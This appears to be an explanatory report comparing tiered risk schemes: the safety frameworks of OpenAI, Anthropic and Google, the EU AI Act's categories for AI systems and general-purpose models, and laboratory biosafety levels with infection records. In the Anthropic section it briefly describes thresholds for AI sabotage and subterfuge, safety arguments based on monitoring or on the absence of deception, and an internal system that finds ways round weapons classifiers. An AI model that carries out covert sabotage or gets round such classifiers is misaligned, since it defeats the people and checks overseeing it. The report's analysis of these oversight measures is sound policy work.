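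In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision only on 18 August 2026, after the first warning about Astra, and had not published a new version by early December. Two of OpenAI's posts suggest what may change. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, with sealed-off environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. If the new framework follows these posts, a model's stage of development will affect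 its safeguards as much as its tier does, and some duties will begin before testers have placed it in a tier.

### How Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

Anthropic began with the most clearly tiered scheme of the three. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels. In the 2023 version, a level described both a class of models and their safeguards, so people spoke of an "ASL-2 model". Version 2.0, in October 2024, assessed models against capability thresholds and used ASLs only for safeguards. According to the list of updates in Anthropic (2026), reaching certain thresholds required the company to upgrade to the ASL-3 security standard or the ASL-3 deployment standard. One model could therefore need stricter protection against theft without needing stricter controls on its users.

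In March 2025 Anthropic added another threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for AI research into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Each threshold had its own required safeguards, so a single number described a model less and less well. Meanwhile the company had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about what such models could do.

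Anthropic's one major upgrade, in May 2025, went fairly well. The company activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models, mainly against people with modest resources who might seek help with chemical or biological weapons. It developed better classifiers to meet the standard. These are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic regards this as evidence that the policy made it build stronger safeguards without placing an unreasonable burden on the business.

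Anthropic gives three reasons for restructuring its policy before the higher levels applied. First, test results had often left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Second, governments had moved slowly, especially the US government. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the strongest security level on RAND's scale, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

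Version 3.0, in February 2026, therefore stopped using ASLs to define future requirements. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds and pairs each with a conclusion that a developer should be able to argue for. One threshold covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage because they have access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge. The developer should make a strong argument that the system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The argument might rest on monitoring, on limits to what the model can do, or on evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

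Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives an example of such an argument. Its case on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Under the old scheme, outsiders could in principle check whether Anthropic had put a listed safeguard in place. Now they have to judge whether a long argument is convincing, which is harder, although they get far more information. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate.

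### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

The more controversial change in version 3.0 is to Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. For each threshold, the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do, and separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

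For some thresholds, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for the whole industry. When a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation. The gap is wider for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even a well-funded team could not reliably defeat, which would probably mean security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic still sorts models by capability threshold, but it now recommends the stricter safeguards instead of requiring them.

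Anthropic defends the split as an answer to a collective action problem. If it paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some of its commitments also apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, says one original goal was to create "forcing functions", meaning that a company would hurry to build safeguards once it had declared a model unsafe to train without them. ASL-3 seems to have worked this way. A requirement that no company can meet alone gives its engineers no achievable target, and the company must eventually either stop or reinterpret the rule.

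In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and it values the new reports and public goals for their transparency. But the reports and goals still rely largely on the company's account of itself, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Koessler and colleagues' warning about competitors also applies here, because if every company makes strict safeguards depend on what the others do, each can wait for the rest to act.

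Google and OpenAI already had some room to take competitors into account. Google compares its models with those of competitors and says its security recommendations have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. OpenAI can lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after a competitor has released such a model.

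Anthropic now publishes goals and grades its own progress instead of setting binding requirements at the higher levels. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways round its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can therefore produce results, at least when the company chooses a target it thinks it can reach.

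Outsiders have gained a somewhat larger role. Anthropic must have outside experts review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Since version 3.2 of its policy, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, effective from July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

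### The three schemes compared

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but they define it very differently. A model reaches Google's higher research CCL if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is either a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. OpenAI's Critical level is either a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

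If a generation took 20 weeks before automation, and both companies measured from that baseline, AI progress would pass Anthropic's threshold when a generation took 10 weeks and OpenAI's when it took 4. A model that cut the time to 7 weeks could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold while OpenAI still classified it as only High.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is sorted | Models, by capability in four areas | Models and agent systems, by capability in three areas | Models, by capability and, for sabotage, by how much people rely on them |
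| Number of levels | One to three per area: five CCLs and two TCLs in all | Two per area: High and Critical | No common ladder; four separate thresholds |
| What each level triggers | TCL: risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. CCL: also a safety case and a recommended security level | High: safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company plans for each threshold, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
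| Who decides | An internal governance function that Google does not identify | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The company, with outside review of Risk Reports in some cases |

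## How the EU AI Act sorts uses and models

The categories in the EU's AI Act are law, and a company that misclassifies its product can face a fine, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set their own thresholds and can change them. The Act sorts AI systems by use and the general-purpose models inside them on a separate scale, so one product can meet several criteria at once and have to comply with the duties attached to each.

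### One chatbot, several checks

Suppose a software company uses Larch, the invented language model that ranked job applicants earlier, to build a chatbot that it sells to banks. The chatbot interviews loan applicants, reads their bank statements and gives each a credit score. Under the Act, the software company is the provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and a bank that uses the chatbot is a deployer.

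The provider must first ask whether the Act applies. The definition of an AI system in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, is broad. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The chatbot clearly qualifies. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

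Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including inferring employees' emotions at work and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. A loan chatbot could come close to two other prohibited practices. The first is social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A score based on repayment history should be safe, but one that marked applicants down for years of social media posts might not be. The second is exploiting people's economic situation in a way that causes significant harm, for instance by steering desperate applicants into loans that will ruin them. This example assumes that the chatbot does neither.

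Article 6 then gives two routes into the high-risk category. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is a product under the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment. Examples include medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. AI that only assists users, adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. None of this affects the loan chatbot, because it isn't a safety component of any product.

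The chatbot falls under the other route, Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The particular use must be on the list, not just within one of these areas. Annex III lists credit scoring under essential services, so the chatbot is presumed to be high-risk. Article 6(3) lets some providers rebut that presumption, but not if their system profiles people, as this one does.

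The software company must therefore manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is suitably accurate and secure. Wachter (2024) points out in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* that providers of most Annex III systems check their own conformity with these requirements, without an outside body. They also register the system in an EU database. The bank has fewer duties, mainly oversight, monitoring and record-keeping. Because the chatbot scores credit, the bank must also assess the chatbot's effects on fundamental rights, which the Act doesn't require of most private companies. If the bank rejects an applicant based on the score, the applicant can demand an explanation.

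The provider still has to check the transparency duties in Article 50. The chatbot must make clear to applicants that they are dealing with an AI system. If it also read emotions from applicants' voices, the bank would have to tell them so. Article 5 would not forbid this, since its ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools. But Annex III lists emotion recognition under biometrics, so the chatbot would be high-risk on two grounds.

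### Why the pyramid misleads

The Commission usually presents the Act as a pyramid of four risk levels, from top to bottom: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. In the pyramid, transparency duties belong to the limited level, but the loan chatbot has both transparency duties and high-risk duties. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, argues that "limited risk" isn't a level, because Article 50 applies in parallel with the other categories.

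Gil Gasiola also finds a level missing from the pyramid, which he calls "non-high risk". A provider that uses Article 6(3) to take a listed system out of the high-risk category must still document its reasoning and register the system. These duties are much lighter than those for high-risk systems, but minimal-risk systems have neither of them.

The exceptions to the prohibitions cause a further problem. The Act bans employers from using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Gil Gasiola reads this exception as a judgement that the benefits justify a risk that remains excessive, and he would put such systems directly into the high-risk category. He treats software that predicts crime differently. The ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other crime prediction tools fall outside it because lawmakers did not regard their risk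 as excessive, so they should go through the remaining checks like any other system. The Act does not state this distinction, but it is a sensible reading, since otherwise a single exception could in principle move a system from forbidden to almost unregulated.

A small change in what a product does can lead to a very different result under these checks. The table compares the loan chatbot with a version that only collects applicants' documents and sorts them by type for a loan officer.

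| Check | Chatbot that scores applicants | Version that only sorts documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 5) | No, if it avoids social scoring and exploitation | No |
| Product safety (Article 6(1)) | No | No |
| Listed use (Annex III) | Yes, credit scoring | Arguably, as part of assessing credit |
| Exemption (Article 6(3)) | Unavailable, because it profiles people | Probably available |
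| Transparency (Article 50) | Must disclose that it is AI | Must disclose that it is AI |
| Result | Full high-risk duties and disclosure | Documented assessment, registration and disclosure |

The AI literacy duty applies to both versions.

### When a provider can declare a listed use not high-risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption. Every system with a listed use was high-risk, however minor its part in the decision. As Gil Gasiola recounts, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both wanted the category to depend on the actual risk as well as the listed use. The final Act still presumes that a system with a listed use is high-risk, but lets the provider rebut that presumption.

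Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This applies where the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting loan documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a loan officer's finished letter.
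- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. For example, it might show that one loan officer has become unusually strict.
- It does preparatory work for a listed assessment, such as translating an applicant's payslips.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. This narrows the exemption considerably. Credit scores do not qualify for it, and Larch's ranking of job applicants would not either.

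Some systems are hard to classify. A chatbot that writes a two-paragraph summary of each applicant for the loan officer could be doing preparatory work, but a busy officer might follow a slanted summary without reading anything else. The summary might also amount to profiling, depending on how far it evaluates the applicant. It is also debatable whether the four conditions are a closed list. Gil Gasiola describes them as examples, which would allow a provider to argue that a system is harmless for some other reason. But the rest of Article 6 suggests that the list is closed, because it lets the Commission add conditions when there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that certain listed systems pose no significant risk. That power would have little point if providers could already rely on other grounds.

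A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give national authorities the assessment on request. It doesn't need prior approval. Wachter calls this an "assessment-based loophole". She considers the conditions vague and objects that the company with the most to gain from the exemption decides whether it applies. Authorities may lack the time and staff to check, and the public can't see the assessments. She would have preferred a fixed category for each intended use.

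The main reply to Wachter's objection is that fixed categories catch harmless tools. Without the exemption, software that removes duplicate files would need a full risk management system just because a bank used it on credit applications. Authorities can also re-examine an exempted system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the high-risk duties. Abolishing the exemption wouldn't end self-assessment either, because most providers of listed high-risk systems certify their own conformity. Wachter's objection is still strong on enforcement, because an authority can challenge an assessment only if it knows that the system exists. This makes the registration duty more important than it looks.

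The Commission nevertheless proposed to delete that duty as part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council both reinstated it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the agreement. The final regulation describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where they offer the system. Registration will still help authorities find these systems, but it will give outsiders less information with which to question an exemption. A journalist, for example, will be able to find out that a company claimed its software does only preparatory work, but not why the company thought so.

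Commission guidance might settle some of the difficult cases, but it is late. The Act required guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) appeared in May. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The guidelines were still a draft when the Omnibus was published in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date.

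### The postponed high-risk duties

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus delayed those for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The documentation duty for exempted systems is in the same part of the Act, so for listed uses it also starts in December 2027. Until then, the loan chatbot provider's only system-level duties are to avoid the prohibited practices, support AI literacy and tell applicants that they are dealing with AI.

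Parliament and the Council gave two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The Commission had suggested starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by final deadlines at the latest. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will start then even if the standards are not ready.

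The delay also enlarges a permanent exception. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus makes clear that having sold one unit is enough to qualify. If the software company lawfully sells its chatbot to a single bank in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version to other banks without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private users have no such deadline. The exception may matter less for a chatbot than for a machine with a stable design, because developers update most software often, but that will depend on how authorities interpret a "significant" change.

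### Disputes over the list of uses

Wachter considers the high-risk list too narrow. It omits recommender systems, AI in the media, most uses in science, most of finance and insurance, and consumer products such as chatbots and pricing algorithms. She also criticizes the prohibitions for their exceptions and would have banned outright both predictive policing and real-time facial recognition in public. In her view, lobbying by large technology companies and some member states weakened the Act.

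Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use to the list without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore add another kind of employment software. Recommender systems in the media would probably need new legislation, since no existing area obviously covers them. New prohibitions also need legislation. The Omnibus added some in 2026, including one on "nudification" apps, so lawmakers can extend the Act when there is enough political agreement.

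Other legal scholars object more to how lawmakers drew up the list than to its length. When the Commission changes the list, Article 7 requires it to consider factors such as how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, whether a bad outcome is reversible, and how large the benefits are. But no official document explains how lawmakers applied such criteria to the original list. While preparing the law, the Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultation. These critics conclude that the categories are a political compromise, not a finding about risk. They also want regulators to weigh benefits directly against risks, whereas Article 7 makes benefit one factor among many.

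They are right about the origin of the list, and their remedy would not necessarily produce the longer list that Wachter wants. Better evidence might show that some listed uses are fairly safe, and Article 7 allows the Commission to remove those if the overall level of protection does not fall. But evidence of unfair treatment is hard to collect before anyone has to keep records of it, and some of the high-risk duties are duties to keep such records. Waiting for proof would have left the people most affected without protection. Kaminski's objection to averaging also applies to weighing benefits against risks, since a bank's faster decisions may benefit thousands of borrowers without making it acceptable to reject one applicant because of her ethnicity.

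Gil Gasiola gives the proportionality argument for tiers a legal basis, since all EU legislation must be proportionate and the Act defines AI very broadly. This doesn't justify any particular list of what belongs in each tier.

### How the Act sorts general-purpose models

The Act defines general-purpose models as ones that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. It places a model in the upper class, for models with "systemic risk", if the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model.

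No provider could apply that test with confidence, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, such as Larch, meets it. The test and the presumption can give different results as the technology advances, because the test compares a model with the current best, while the threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may be far behind by 2026 and still exceed 10^25.

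There are three ways to correct the result:

- The provider can rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, the model stays in the upper class.
- The Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.
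- The Commission can change the threshold itself, or add benchmarks and other indicators to it, without a new law.

Larch's developer therefore has to prove that a model above the threshold is safe enough for the lower class, while the Commission has to justify moving a smaller model into the higher one. Under Article 6(3), by contrast, a provider can act on its own conclusion immediately.

The model's class and the system's category are independent. Larch's developer must meet the duties for models with systemic risk whether the product built on Larch scores loan applicants or recommends films. A bank's credit-scoring system would be high-risk even if it were built on a tiny model.

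This arrangement was among the last things lawmakers settled. In late 2023 they were considering extra duties for "very capable foundation models" and for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with many users. In an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google objected to both the number of tiers and the way of measuring them. Google wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI only where companies used it for high-risk purposes, and to leave the most advanced models to a code of practice.

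Google argued against compute as a measure because it doesn't reflect how carefully a company builds a model. Two developers might use the same number of operations, but only one might check its data for bias and test the model continuously. Google compared this with car safety, where regulators crash-test the finished car rather than inspect the details of its production. It considered user numbers no better, since a model with few users can do great damage if those users run critical services. If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted performance tests to define it.

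Google had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its paper conceded that suitable tests were "very nascent", that capability is not the same as risk, and that wider use might make harm from a known danger more likely. Performance tests therefore could not have replaced the compute threshold as a legal rule in 2023. The final Act dropped the tier for systems "at scale", kept the presumption based on compute, and made capability tests and user numbers grounds for designation. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for weaker rules on these models, partly on behalf of the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

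Wachter agrees with Google that compute is a poor proxy for risk, but she draws the opposite conclusion and calls for binding minimum standards for general-purpose models and the products built on them. She argues that models of every size produce bias, misinformation and invented facts, and cites racist and sexist output from an Aleph Alpha model below the threshold. The Act limits "systemic risk" to dangers specific to the most capable models, so a defender of the two classes could answer that ordinary bias doesn't qualify. That answer is hard to sustain because the preamble's examples of systemic risk include the spread of false or discriminatory content, which small models can also produce.

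## What biosafety levels show

Biosafety levels are decades older than the AI schemes they inspired, so we can judge them by a long record of accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the standard American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The first edition appeared in 1984. The manual uses two scales that people often confuse because both run from 1 to 4. Risk groups classify microbes, and biosafety levels (BSLs) classify the measures a laboratory takes when working with them.

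### How a laboratory gets its level

A laboratory director starts with the microbe's risk group. CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from the manual's fifth edition, gives the NIH definitions. Group 1 microbes are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Microbes in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, for which a treatment may exist in group 3 but usually does not in group 4.

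The director then looks at the planned procedure, since the same microbe is more dangerous in some procedures than in others. Shaking, blending or pipetting a liquid can release an aerosol, a mist of particles small enough to inhale. In one experiment, a device that breaks up cells with sound released about 200 times as much aerosol at its riskiest setting as at its safest. The bacterium that causes Q fever can infect someone who inhales about ten particles. If the safest setting exposed a worker to an average of 0.05 particles (an invented figure), the riskiest would expose her to ten. The director, often with help from a biosafety committee, also has to consider the staff's training and whether the equipment works.

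This assessment results in a biosafety level. The table follows the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), which ABSA International, a professional association of biosafety specialists, wrote to accompany the sixth edition. A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated workbench that keeps contaminated air away from the worker.

| Level | Suitable work | Main measures added |
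|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-studied microbes not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Training, a safety manual, gloves, hand-washing, no food or drink, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme, a biosafety cabinet for anything that may splash or create an aerosol |
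| BSL-3 | Microbes that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | A cabinet for all infectious work, two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows into the laboratory, yearly tests of the facility |
| BSL-4 | Exotic microbes that are frequently fatal and have no vaccine or treatment, and related ones whose risk is unknown | Air-supplied suits or similar protection, airlocks, a shower on leaving, a sealed inner shell, daily inspections |

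Each biosafety level includes the measures of the levels below it, so the scheme is a common minimum with three stricter tiers above it. CDC describes the biosafety manual as advisory, though it recognises that some people use it as regulation, and says that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

The CDC warns against both underestimating a risk, which makes harm more likely, and imposing excessive safeguards, which cost money, add little safety and may tempt staff to get around them. The earlier cost model left out this temptation. If workers evade burdensome rules, a strict uniform requirement protects less, a drawback its price doesn't reflect.

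The advice tends to be cautious when information is lacking. North Dakota State University's chart of the fifth edition's levels puts close relatives of a BSL-4 microbe at BSL-4 until there are data to justify a different level.

### Why the WHO moved to core requirements

The World Health Organization (WHO) used to relate risk groups to biosafety levels (BSLs) in a table. Alfaisal University's *Classification of infective microorganisms by risk group* reproduces the earlier scheme, including a warning that the table did not "equate" the two. Many people equated them anyway and assigned group 3 microbes to BSL-3 laboratories, whatever work they planned to do.

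The fourth edition of the WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual*, published in 2020, drops this approach. Every laboratory must meet a set of core requirements, which cover good working practice, trained staff, building design, receipt and storage of specimens, waste, protective equipment, laboratory equipment, emergencies and occupational health. According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, a laboratory adds heightened control measures or maximum containment if its risk assessment shows that the core requirements are not enough.

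The WHO's main reason is that the risk of working with a microbe depends on the concentration of the sample and the procedure as well as the microbe's inherent characteristics. In its COVID-19 example, people do rapid tests outside laboratories, while isolating the live virus calls for heightened measures. A single level for the virus would have been too strict for the tests or too lax for the isolation work.

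The other reason is money. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* presents case-by-case assessment as a way to use resources better and keep laboratories sustainable. A laboratory might need a cabinet for one risky step but no second door or special ventilation. Under a fixed package of requirements, it would have to pay for all three or stop the work, and a poor country that stopped diagnosing a disease would not be much safer.

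The drawback of the risk-based approach is that somebody has to assess the risk. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, support the approach but report that laboratories find it hard to adopt because staff are unfamiliar with the methods, resist change and disagree about how much risk is tolerable. A fixed table is crude, but a small laboratory without a biosafety specialist can apply it. The WHO's core requirements partly address this problem, since they protect people even where the assessment is poor. The American manual also now puts more weight on risk assessment, but it has kept the four levels.

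### Where infections happen

Blacksell and colleagues searched published papers, databases and news reports from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 laboratory-acquired infections with 51 pathogens, and eight deaths.

| Pathogen | Infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* Typhimurium | 154 | 1 |
| *Brucella*, all species | 28 | 0 |
| *Salmonella enteritidis* | 21 | 0 |
| *Cryptosporidium* | 16 | 0 |
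| Vaccinia virus | 13 | 0 |
| *Neisseria meningitidis* | 7 | 3 |
| *Yersinia pestis* (plague) | 2 | 2 |
| Ebola virus | 1 | 1 |
| Bovine spongiform encephalopathy | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 66 | 0 |

Pathogens in risk group 2 caused 251 of the infections, or 81%. Group 3 caused 39 and group 4 caused three. The remaining 16 involved pathogens that countries classify differently or that have no group. About 69% of infections followed procedural errors, such as choosing the wrong protective equipment or not washing hands after taking off gloves. The core requirements and BSL-1 both cover basic practices of this kind.

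Blacksell and colleagues had no figures for how many people work with each group of pathogens or for how long, so their counts do not show that low-level laboratories are more dangerous. Group 2 caused about six times as many infections as groups 3 and 4 together. If people spend more than six times as many hours on group 2 pathogens, an hour of that work is less likely to infect someone than an hour with groups 3 and 4. Without one *Salmonella* outbreak of 109 cases, the ratio of infections falls to about 3.4. Group 2 pathogens are common in hospitals, colleges and diagnostic laboratories, so the ratio of hours may well exceed either figure. CDC likewise notes that a high count for one microbe may reflect how often people use it.

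Blacksell and colleagues suggest frequent exposure as one explanation for the larger number of infections in low-level laboratories, and say that workers may also take less care with microbes they regard as low-risk. They add that strict requirements for groups 3 and 4 reduce the number of people who could be infected. Low-level laboratories probably have more infections mainly because there are more of these laboratories, though carelessness contributes to an extent that nobody can measure from these data. A regulator who wants to prevent as many infections as possible may still have reason enough to look at them, since cheap improvements there would reach most of the people who get infected.

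The *Salmonella* outbreak gives better evidence about what goes wrong. CDC's *2011 Salmonella Outbreak Associated with Lab Exposure* (2012) describes 109 infections across 38 states between August 2010 and June 2011, with one death. Of 32 patients studied, 60% had been exposed to a microbiology laboratory in the week before they fell ill, compared with 2% of 64 people who had had other illnesses. The strain matched one that suppliers sold to laboratories, and several teaching and clinical laboratories with sick students or staff had it. Some patients were young children who lived with someone who worked or studied in a laboratory, and CDC warned that people can carry bacteria home on coats, pens and notebooks.

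CDC then surveyed laboratories with and without linked illnesses. Their written safety policies were similar, but staff in the affected laboratories were less likely to know about biosafety training materials, and unaffected laboratories were more likely to teach people the symptoms of *Salmonella* infection. This comparison is more informative than one between risk groups because the laboratories do similar work, though a survey cannot prove that the training prevented infections.

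CDC advised teachers to use harmless or weakened strains where possible, a small change that removes most of the danger. Yet outbreaks continued. CDC's *Human Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Linked to Microbiology Laboratories* (2014) reports 41 more cases, and CDC's *Lab Advisory* (2017) reports another 24 in 16 states. According to PoultryMed's *Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Associated with a Community College Microbiology Laboratory*, students in one outbreak were working with *Salmonella* even though professional guidelines recommended that they first be competent at BSL-1 work. The college did not follow a suitable rule that already existed for that tier.

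Reporting biases affect all these numbers. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Blacksell and colleagues think published reports may favour severe cases, which would make group 2 infections look rarer than they are. A student who catches *Salmonella* in a laboratory may also mistakenly blame a restaurant. CDC noticed the 2010 outbreak only because a national network compares the genetic patterns of bacteria from patients.

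Canadian laboratories must report incidents to a national system, which *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents* (El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues, 2022) describes. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) found that *Salmonella* and *E. coli* caused six of the nine infections reported in that period. Common bacteria therefore caused most of the infections under compulsory reporting too, although nine cases are very few. Most of the people infected were highly educated and had years of experience, which is evidence against blaming students alone.

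A larger review found a similar pattern. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227 infections and five deaths. The share of infected people who died was similar, at about 3% in research laboratories and 2% in clinical ones.

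Escapes from laboratories, unlike infections inside them, mostly involved the higher risk groups. Blacksell and colleagues found 16 escapes, 12 of which involved group 3 pathogens. Most infected nobody, but in 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria that infected 10,528 people. That is 34 times as many as all the laboratory-acquired infections the review found over two decades. Stricter measures for dangerous microbes are therefore well justified, and the infections in the lower tiers justify decent minimum requirements for everyone else.

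### Dangerous material treated as harmless

Some of the most serious lapses began when staff wrongly believed they had killed a dangerous microbe. Dead microbes need far less containment, so this mistake moves live ones into a lower tier.

In June 2014, scientists in a high-containment laboratory at the CDC treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical and checked a sample for growth. They saw none after 24 hours and sent the material to BSL-2 laboratories, where staff handled it without the protection that live anthrax requires. Growth appeared later on a plate left in the incubator. Blacksell and colleagues list no infections from this incident.

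The following year, investigators discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead. Dugway used radiation to kill the spores, but some survived and its tests failed to detect them. The recipients had no reason to take precautions against live anthrax. Again there were no known infections.

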